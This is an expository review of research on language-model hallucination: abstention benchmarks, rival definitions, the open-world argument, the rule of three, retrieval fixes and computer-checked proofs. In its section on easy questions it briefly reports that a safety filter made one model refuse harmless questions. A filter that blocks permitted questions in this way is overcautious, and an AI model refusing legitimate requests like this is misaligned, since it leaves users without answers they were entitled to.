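In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models admit ignorance when asked about things that don't exist. They created 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Another language model judged which replies were abstentions, and all others counted as hallucinations.

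They tested 23 models, most of them on parts of the collection. The table gives the percentage of replies about invented technical terms that were hallucinations:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
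| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Most models did much better when asked directly whether a concept exists than when asked what it means, which assumes it does. Larger and newer models were not always better. The larger Llama model explained invented terms about twice as often as the smaller one, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor on three of the four questions.

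A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on this test, so low rates are hard to interpret on their own. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common, real concepts. Most models declined these much less often, but the models that declined most often on invented concepts, including the smaller Llama model, also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

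An abstention can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false claims about something related. One model, asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", replied that no such event was widely known but then described a similar incident that had not happened.

These models had no web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstain correctly, probably because they find no results, but expect the problem to persist for rare concepts, where a search may return a few poor matches. Their data partly support this concern, because models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on rare real ones (correlation 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common ones).

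Models differ widely in how readily they decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could reply "NA" if they didn't know the species. They declined 66% of the time and made up a classification 33.6% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano did best, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5. This fits the point that a model doesn't need to know much to recognise that it doesn't know something.

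### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some benchmarks now score wrong answers below abstentions. One is AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which tests factual knowledge in several fields. Its main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero.

In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67% in an earlier ranking, so it answered about 24% wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. The error rate halved without the model declining more questions, because it answered more of them correctly.

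Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In the earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can know few of the answers, and to score 1% it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer. Someone choosing a model by this rate alone would pick it over models that know far more.

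### Whether abstention is enough

Abstention is most justified for arbitrary facts missing from the training data. A guess at an unknown birthday is almost certainly wrong, so a model loses nearly nothing by declining. The same was largely true of the questions GPT-5-mini declined.

But people also use language models to write new things, such as a summary of a new letter or a program for an unusual task. Declining these requests would make a general model less useful. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite a trade-off between validity and breadth in models that go beyond their training data. A model that has learned a rule, such as how to add, can give new answers without hallucinating, so it is an exception to Das and Srivastava's stronger conclusion that only a model that never says anything new can avoid hallucination entirely.

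Many tasks fall between recalling birthdays and computing sums. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 programming tasks. If it declines them all, it avoids about 100 errors but loses about 900 useful programs. Better confidence estimates would help it decline the tasks it would fail, but some doubt would remain about most of the others.

Under the formula for confidence targets, the penalty for an error is 99 points at a target of 99%, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. A model meant to rule out errors completely should therefore decline every question about which it has any doubt. It could then answer only what it can look up, calculate or check, much like the database with a calculator. With a lower target it could attempt far more questions, but it would sometimes be wrong. Abstention can therefore make a general model more reliable, but making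 it error-free would mean giving up much of its generality.

A model can reduce this loss by giving a less specific answer instead of declining. If it had no more precise information about Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, it could reply "sometime in autumn", which would be true and informative. It could also give a likely answer and say that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention leaves out these possibilities.

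## How the scope of the task enters the definition of hallucination

What counts as an error in a model's reply depends on the task. A model writing a detective story should invent characters, but if it invents a colleague for a real detective in a biography, it has hallucinated. Even a true statement can be an error. If a user asks for a strict summary of a company's earnings report, the model shouldn't add the founder's name, because readers would assume it came from the report.

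*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on which researchers would disagree. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Theorists disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable partly because they count different outputs as hallucinations.

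### How the meaning widened

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that feels real but has no external cause. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that researchers borrowed the word because generated text can seem to rest on something real when it doesn't. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers first used it in machine translation, for fluent translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source document didn't support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. It now covers actions too, as when a program operating a web page tries to click a "Submit" button on a page with only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

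According to the survey, the standard definition of hallucination is text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition applies to a question asked without a document only if "source" can also mean general knowledge of the world, and many later researchers have read it that way.

The technical terms are also defined inconsistently. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a source text in which apples can be green, yellow or red. A reply that apples can only be blue is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. A reply that all apples are delicious is an extrinsic one, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. But Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or reality. A true statement that is missing from the source is therefore an extrinsic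 hallucination under Brunello's definition, but not a hallucination under Kalai and colleagues' definition.

Some classifications of hallucination also include failures to follow instructions. In another of Brunello's examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model correctly answers, in English, that the capital is Paris instead of translating the question.

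Kees van Deemter's 2024 paper *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* examines such classifications for systems that turn data into text, and proposes a synthesis based on logic. In this synthesis, a text adds something if it doesn't follow from the data, and omits something if the data don't follow from the text. Suppose the data say that Canberra is Australia's capital and was founded in 1913. The sentence "Canberra is the capital and lies on a lake" then adds the lake and omits the date. This comparison needs a definite set of data, which a chatbot that answers questions from memory doesn't have. Xu and colleagues cite van Deemter's paper when they explain why they replace the real world with a function.

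### Six definitions and three replies

Suppose a user gives a model a passage that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, then asks what the capital is. The only answer recorded as correct is "Canberra". The source of the training text often names Canberra as the capital, but never says when Canberra was founded or contains "I don't know". The table applies six definitions of hallucination to three possible replies.

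| What counts as a hallucination | "Sydney" | "Canberra, founded in 1913" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Conflict with the world | Yes | No | No |
| Any departure from the single correct answer (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any output outside a set of acceptable answers (Suzuki and colleagues) | Yes | No, if the set includes it | Yes, unless the set includes it |
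| Any output that the true distribution cannot produce (Das and Srivastava) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A definite wrong answer (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |

No reply gets the same verdict under all six definitions. "Sydney" comes closest, but a researcher who studies summaries would accept it because it agrees with the passage.

All three replies are hallucinations under two of the definitions, but for different reasons. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, the reply about 1913 is wrong because it isn't the string "Canberra". Under Das and Srivastava's, it is wrong only because the source doesn't contain it. If the source were a forum where somebody had called Sydney the capital, "Sydney" would count as a fact. Kalai and Vempala prevent this by assuming that the source contains no falsehoods. They also count only false factoids as hallucinations, so "I don't know" isn't a hallucination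 because it contains no factoid.

A set of acceptable answers is the most flexible of these devices. Suzuki and colleagues mention the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. If a model is asked whether the hypothesis is true, neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct, but the set can include the answer that those axioms don't settle it. But the definition leaves the hard part, deciding which answers are acceptable, to whoever writes the set.

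The definitions "conflict with the world" and "a definite wrong answer" classify all three replies the same way but would classify fiction differently. Kalai and colleagues make an exception for falsehoods that a user has asked for, such as a story. They also consider defining hallucination as output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Their lower bound still holds under this definition, because they assume error-free training data, which can't provide a basis for a false statement. But output with no basis can still be true, as it would have been if DeepSeek-V3 had correctly guessed Adam Kalai's birthday without having learned it.

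### One definition with several settings

Liu and colleagues try to fit all these uses into one definition. Anyone who wants to apply it must first specify three things:

1. A reference world $W$, which determines what is true. It could be a document, a database, a chess position or the real world.
2. A view, which is the part of that world the model can see.
3. A conflict policy $P$, which determines which source prevails when two disagree.

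Given an input $x$, these settings make each claim $c$ true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, the output is a hallucination when at least one of them is false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\quad T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

In the Australia example, "Canberra" is a hallucination if the policy ranks the passage above the real world, and "Sydney" is one if the policy ranks the real world above the passage. The first two rows of the table are therefore the same definition with different settings.

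Unsupported claims are harder to fit into Liu and colleagues' definition. In one of their examples, a model is asked about Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but the model replies that its capital is Freedstadt, on the east coast, and that its population is two million. Liu and colleagues mark the claims about the capital as false but the population as unknown, so the population claim alone would not make the reply a hallucination. The founder's name in a strict summary would also be unknown, unless the designer declares the source complete and treats everything missing from it as false. The older definition for summaries therefore fits theirs only with this extra rule.

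They also want to separate hallucination from other failures. A program that correctly sees the "Cancel" button but presses it because of a bad plan has made a planning error. They use another category for a model that is unsure but states an answer confidently because its training rewarded confidence. This seems to conflict with their formula, under which any false claim is a hallucination whatever caused it. It would also exclude from hallucination the guesses that Kalai and colleagues set out to explain. The formula seems the better guide, since a user who receives a wrong date can't tell whether the model believed it.

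A companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), applies the definition to grid worlds, chess and computer terminals, where a program has access to the full state of the world. If a model outputs the claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move, the program can check the board and find that a pawn is in the way. The best models made few mistakes about what they had directly observed, but still had trouble recalling earlier observations and predicting the effects of actions. When reports in the environment conflicted with their own observations, models tended to follow the reports. This would be correct under a conflict policy that gave such reports priority.

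For open-ended questions, Liu and colleagues concede that no complete reference world exists. They suggest a limited substitute with a fixed date, such as a copy of Wikipedia, and accept that a test then measures agreement with that copy rather than truth. Their definition is best understood as a template for designers to fill in. It makes disagreements easier to find, but whether an output counts as a hallucination still depends on what the designers specify, and they can complete the template only for a fairly narrow task.

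### Whether every error should count

Xu and colleagues first describe hallucinations as plausible output that is incorrect or nonsensical. Their theorem, however, covers any departure from the one correct output, which makes inevitability easier to prove but less informative. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adopts their formal definition, concludes that current and future models will always hallucinate, and then lists kinds of hallucination that include defamation, false financial information and invented legal cases. This can mislead, because the theorem doesn't show that any of these must occur. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would hallucinate under the formal definition without producing any of them.

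A developer could also reduce or even eliminate a model's reported hallucinations by narrowing the definition, without changing the model's outputs. If only contradictions of the training data count, the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave are not hallucinations unless the right one was in its data. Kalai and Vempala note that mistakes about systematic facts may not count either, because many people call them reasoning or arithmetic errors. Leaving those out would exclude miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which Kalai and colleagues later classed as an intrinsic hallucination, and errors on most of the tasks that Xu and colleagues list as too slow for a model to compute.

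The hallucination rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Kalai and colleagues treat a long response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they say that degrees of hallucination would be natural here. Suppose a model writes biographies with 50 claims each, and each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true. Then 1% of its claims are false, but about 39% of its biographies contain a falsehood. Longer biographies would raise the second figure without changing the first.

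Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. When a system summarises a medical consultation, a false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife would probably do little harm. He would prefer a system that makes more errors in total if it makes fewer damaging ones.

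He would also count misleading true statements as hallucinations. A report on a basketball game said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Under the formal definitions above, this is a hallucination only if the person who writes the set of acceptable answers thinks to exclude it. Other cases are unclear, such as whether an attraction 10 km away is "close".

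Reiter's approach suits a developer who knows what the users need. It is less suitable for a theorem, which requires a precise definition of hallucination. The most important distinction for whether models can avoid hallucination is between a false statement and an admission of ignorance, because several of the impossibility results depend on treating the two alike.

### Bowen Xu's argument from an open world

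Bowen Xu also rejects a definition that covers every error, but he still concludes that hallucination is inevitable. He divides errors by cause into outdated knowledge, false memorisation and false generalisation, and counts only the last two as hallucination. False memorisation occurs when a model contradicts something in its own training data, and false generalisation when it extends its experience to a new case and turns out to be wrong.

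Suppose a model has seen the sequence 1, 2, 4. If it later says that the third number was 5, it has memorised falsely. Bowen Xu considers this correctable in principle, because the model has only a finite amount of past experience to match. The model also needs enough memory, which Guo and Li showed can be a real limit. Now suppose someone asks for the fourth number. It is 8 if each number is double the one before, but 7 if the gaps grow by one each time. Both rules fit the first three numbers, so the model has no way to determine which is right until someone reveals the fourth.

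To generalise this point, he appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem. He cites David Wolpert and William Macready's version, which concerns methods of searching for the best solution to a problem, but a related version about learning fits his argument better. Suppose a model must answer three new yes-or-no questions, which have eight possible answer keys. Whatever the model guesses, it gets all three right under one key, two right under three keys, one right under another three, and none right under the last, for an average of 1.5. A model that follows the pattern in its training data therefore does no better, on average over all the keys, than a model that always does the opposite.

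The average gives every key equal weight. If keys that continue the pattern are more likely, a model that follows the pattern will do better, as Bowen Xu acknowledges. So the theorem shows that a learner's success always depends on some assumption about the cases it hasn't seen, not that learning is hopeless. Suzuki and colleagues used the learning version to prove their own worst-case bound.

The philosopher David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience can make predictions about the future infallible. Bowen Xu illustrates this with a story usually credited to Bertrand Russell, in which a turkey is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day it is slaughtered.

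From this he argues that errors are avoidable only in what he calls a closed world, where the regularities in past data continue to hold. He thinks an intelligent system must work in an open world, where space and time are unlimited and the tasks aren't fixed in advance. A robot sent to explore an unfamiliar planet, for example, couldn't assume that conditions there resemble those on Earth. A system in an open world must generalise, and some of its generalisations will be wrong.

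This differs from the diagonal argument, to which he has three objections: real inputs and outputs have limited length, a question can have more than one acceptable answer, and not every error is a hallucination. He imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1 and rejects whatever it says. When the model says 2, the tester says the answer is 3. After retraining, the model says 3, and the tester says the answer is 4. Eventually the model says "I don't know", and the tester rejects that too.

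The objection about length creates a problem for his own position. If there are finitely many possible inputs and their correct answers never change, then by his own reasoning enough data could remove every false generalisation as well. Errors must therefore be inevitable either because collecting so much data is impossible in practice or because answers change. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly set such changes aside when they fix the set of acceptable answers, so he has found a gap in their guarantee. But he has also said that errors caused by a changing world are outdated knowledge and not hallucination. It isn't clear which kind of error the turkey makes. Its world may have changed, or the farmer's plan may always have been the same and the turkey inferred the wrong rule from too few days.

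Birthdays don't fit his classification well either. He describes false generalisation as failing to give an answer that is missing from the training data but that a person could infer. Nobody could infer Adam Kalai's exact birthday from other people's. If we read his definition literally, a wrong guess about that birthday is neither false memorisation nor false generalisation, although it is the standard example of a hallucination.

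### What the open world shows about language models

The argument isn't specific to language models. It applies equally to doctors and weather forecasters, and Bowen Xu says that people make the same kinds of error. This makes the conclusion hard to dispute, but it also means the argument can't explain why a chatbot invents a date when most people would say they had no idea. It also can't explain why models differ. In the test with invented species of microbe, some models hardly ever made up a classification and others nearly always did, although all of them faced the same open world. Kalai and colleagues treat unfamiliar prompts as one of several causes of error, so their account allows for such differences.

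The obvious reply to the argument is that a model can abstain, and Bowen Xu's answer to this is only partly convincing. He accepts that a model can avoid errors on unsolvable problems by saying that it can't solve them, but he doesn't want an intelligent machine to answer only what it has memorised, like an old-fashioned database. He says that a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x shouldn't reply "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2.

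This example doesn't help him much, because the answer follows logically from what the system already knows. A system that drew only such conclusions could go beyond its records without risking a false generalisation. He needs cases where the data favour an answer without guaranteeing it, such as the effect of a new drug. A useful system must sometimes commit to an answer in these cases, and it will sometimes be wrong. So his argument shows that a system can't both answer all such questions and always be right. A system that declined to answer them would be less useful, but it wouldn't hallucinate.

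His argument about detectors is better. He says that a second model trained to filter out the first one's errors, as some researchers hope to do, must also generalise to cases it hasn't seen, so the problem remains. A model that has learned from past questions when to abstain has the same weakness, because it may abstain at the wrong times in unfamiliar conditions. An exact-match database doesn't have this weakness, however strange the question.

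Bowen Xu recommends that designers accept some hallucination, build systems that keep revising what they have learned, and try to make the remaining errors ones that people can understand. He grants that these measures are not necessary everywhere, because more data and careful optimisation can often make hallucinations rare or negligible when tasks, space and time are sufficiently limited. This is close to what Suzuki and colleagues claim, but Xu differs from them mainly in what he wants from a model. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can, and he considers handling the open world part of such a system's purpose.

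When designers narrow a task, they can easily forget his condition about time. Addition meets it because sums don't change, but the 193 questions about capitals don't, because countries sometimes move their capitals. Bowen Xu would call the resulting error outdated knowledge, but a user who relied on the answer would still have the wrong city.

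## What measurements show when the domain is narrowed

Most of the theorists agree that errors should become rarer when a task is limited in the right way. Researchers have narrowed systems by training them further on one subject, giving them documents that contain the answer, checking their output with a program, and asking only questions that people find easy. Some tests of these systems produced no errors, which is stronger evidence when the test included more trials.

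### What a test without errors establishes

Suppose a system errs with probability $p$ on each question, independently of the others. The chance that it gets $n$ questions in a row right is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, an error-free test lets us reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

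The 3 is a rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate that fits, at 95% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 37 | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

The result is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. After 100 correct answers, the true rate could be 3%, one in a billion or zero. To show that a system errs less than once in a million questions, a developer would need about three million error-free trials and a reliable way to grade them.

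The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Testing a model on a thousand rewordings of the question about Australia's capital would reveal little about its accuracy on the capitals of the other 192 countries. And if the grader misses some errors, the model's answers can look error-free when they aren't.

When the range of questions is narrow enough, a tester can check every answer and doesn't need the rule. For example, if a system always gives the same reply to the same text, a tester can use a fixed wording to ask it for the capital of each of the 193 UN member states. If every answer is right, the system will make no errors on those questions in that wording unless a country moves its capital. Nobody can test every possible open conversation, so developers have to rely on samples.

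### Further training on one subject

Companies often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it on material from their own field. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, a small model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library for building language models. They chose Lamini because the model had probably not seen the library's function names before.

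The tuned model answered 82% of the test questions correctly and the other 18% incorrectly. Nearly half of the correct answers contained details that the reference answers lacked. The test questions were very similar to the training questions, so this was largely a test of memory. On 38 harder questions, each of which combined two test questions, 24% of the answers were wrong. For example, one answer was that Lamini could process audio and video, but according to the reference answer, the library was not designed for video.

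Porwal and colleagues then examined what the model had learned about 39 individual functions. They separated functions whose names reveal their purpose, such as "add_data", from those with less helpful names, such as "test_cache". Each test included only the functions that had passed the one before:

| Test | Names that reveal the purpose | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
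| Name the function that does a given job | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick the function from five similar names | 1 of 9 | Not tested |
| Recognise its similarity to a function elsewhere | 0 of 1 | Not tested |

Porwal and colleagues report that the model had 0% retrieval on new functions with uncommon names, but they tested only three such functions. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

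The first row is better evidence. The model could describe 87% of the functions with revealing names but only 19% of the others, which suggests it mostly inferred the descriptions from the names. The third row also suggests this, since the model was right once in nine attempts, while random choice among five names would be right about twice.

A model trained on a narrow subject can still invent answers within it. In Miao and Kearns's experiments, rarely repeated facts caused more hallucination. If the same holds here, a model would be more likely to hallucinate about a function that its training examples seldom mention.

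The study is also limited. The training adjusted only about 1% of the model's parameters, and the model is much smaller than current ones. Porwal and colleagues don't compare the tuned model's answers to the test questions with the original model's, so we can't tell from their results whether the training made errors more or less common.

The study's reference descriptions of the functions were summaries written by the original model, which was given all the relevant questions and answers. These summaries were trusted enough to be used for grading the tuned model. This suggests that supplying facts in the prompt may work better than training on them, but the study didn't test that comparison thoroughly.

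### Supplying the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for errors when a model works from a document in this way.

Early systems made many errors even on narrowed tasks. In 2024, Stanford University researchers tested commercial legal research tools that search legal documents before answering, and found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. In a test by the company Databricks that year, none of 13 models answered more than 80% of questions correctly from retrieved text. These models are now old, and the Databricks figure includes failures other than hallucination, so neither result shows how often current systems err.

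Wood and Forbes (2024), in *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, cite the Databricks test as evidence that accurate documents alone don't prevent hallucination. They work for Acurai, which sells a hallucination remedy of the same name. They think every hallucination about supplied text occurs because the model confuses two things with similar names. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was given clear statements about calcium and asked to extract the facts about magnesium, it attributed calcium's properties to magnesium.

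Acurai therefore changes what the model receives:

1. It splits a question that mentions similar things. A question about the chemical and physical properties of calcium and magnesium becomes four questions.
2. It rewrites the passages as short, self-contained statements and sends each question only with the statements that concern it.
3. It replaces confusing names and references with placeholders, then restores the originals in the reply.

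RAGTruth is a public collection of model responses to questions, each asked with three passages supplied. Annotators have marked the hallucinations in the responses. Wood and Forbes selected the cases where GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had contradicted the passages. They put the same questions to the same models through Acurai, compared the new responses with the passages and found no deviations.

With 37 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8% on the error rate. Wood and Forbes give a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the share of hallucinations that their method removes. This interval applies only to cases like those in the test, where the supplied passages were few and nearly all relevant. Wood and Forbes note that modern systems may send a model hundreds of passages, many of them irrelevant.

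The way Wood and Forbes chose the cases also favours Acurai, because a model that hallucinates once in response to a question may not do so again. If GPT-4 erred on each of these questions half the time, asking them again without Acurai would remove about half the errors. Wood and Forbes compare their results with the responses already in RAGTruth, not with new responses from the unaided models. Repetition alone would be very unlikely to give 37 correct answers in 37 cases unless errors were already rare, so Acurai probably did help, but the test doesn't show how much.

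The test also doesn't measure coverage. A response passed if everything in it matched the passages, so a system that copied a single sentence from them would also get a perfect score. Wood and Forbes judged the responses themselves, but they published the responses so that others could check their judgments.

A response that matches its passages may still be false. Wood and Forbes accept this, giving the example of a car company that calls its cars "the best" in its documents. They want the company's chatbot to repeat the claim, whether or not anyone else agrees. They also found contradictions in RAGTruth's passages. One passage says there is no state minimum wage law and later mentions 29 states with a minimum wage above the federal one.

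### Checking the output with a program

In mathematics, checking by computer makes a much stronger guarantee possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

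Nobody could read that much code in a day, but people didn't have to. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
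2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and confirmed that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This check matters because someone could prove anything by adding a convenient axiom.

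The rule of three doesn't apply here, because the checkers examined every step rather than a sample. The proof could be wrong only if the experts misread the statement or several independent checkers share a fault. But we can't tell from the certificate how often Claude made mistakes along the way. It might have produced thousands of invalid steps, which Lean would have rejected.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that report progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

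Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found on 10 October that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof (*On mass-produced math*). The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, later found checkable code for about 45% of papers. Leech and colleagues add that another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

These figures don't give error rates for checked and unchecked work. After four days, 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release, had known faults, but mathematicians could have read only a small part of the release by then. It is also unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs, so the withdrawals can't be counted as failures of checked proofs. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, so if one of the three did have a Lean proof that compiled, that proof presumably established something other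 than the claim OpenAI withdrew.

Such a mismatch is a real possibility, because at the time of the count by Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Some are easy to confirm. For example, one manuscript proves that a certain region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the function that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. But when a problem needs many new definitions, an error in any of them could change what the proof establishes.

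The sign error also shows why errors in a group of results may not be independent, since one mistake invalidated three manuscripts. Another manuscript in the release, on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release, so its proof fails if either is wrong.

The checker didn't give the system broad coverage either. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and reported progress on about 9% of them. If 42% of those results have Lean proofs, then about 4% of the problems posed led to a checked result. That is a remarkable success rate for research mathematics, but a system that could release only checked proofs would have had to abstain on the other 96%.

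### Questions that people find easy

Language models have turned out to handle hard mathematics better than some questions a child could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with the same task but different wording or details.

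Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times, without search or other tools. They then calculated the chance that four of the six replies, drawn at random, would all be right. A model that was right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four replies leave out the wrong one, so its score for four tries is 33%. To be right on a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly four times, or 16 times in all.

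| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Sixteen tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

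The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Part of this drop occurs because even a small chance of error adds up over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random across questions, it would get only 70% of the questions right all 16 times. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

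Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Asking again may correct an occasional slip, but a model that always miscounts the same mugs will give the same wrong number again.

Each of these five models solved at least one question in every family at least once. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that each would completely fail at most about 2.2% of families like these, or 2.7% by the more cautious interval that Kelly and colleagues use. The models could therefore solve questions from nearly every family, but not reliably.

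Narrowing the test to text would have removed many of the errors. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Each of the nine best models had no failures in 83% to 97% of the text question families and 64% to 89% of those with images. More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 67% to 70% on vision families.

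In 8% of the wrong replies, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle whose details had changed. These errors more closely resemble the hallucinations in earlier sections. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong replies.

These rates are higher than we should expect on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that people had shared on social media and kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it in four tries. But 16 of the 18 models in the main test came out after the questions were finished, so the questions weren't chosen for those models' mistakes. The scores also include some failures that aren't wrong answers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 lost about four percentage points because a safety filter blocked harmless questions.

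Four people attempted one question from each family, and 91% of their answers were right, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that fewer than three of them could solve. The best models scored higher on a single try. People were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, while the opposite was true of the models. A designer therefore can't identify a safe domain for a model by asking what people find easy.

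### Long chains of simple steps

Even rare errors become a serious problem when a task has many steps and each must be right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes up to 63 moves, but failed completely with more disks.

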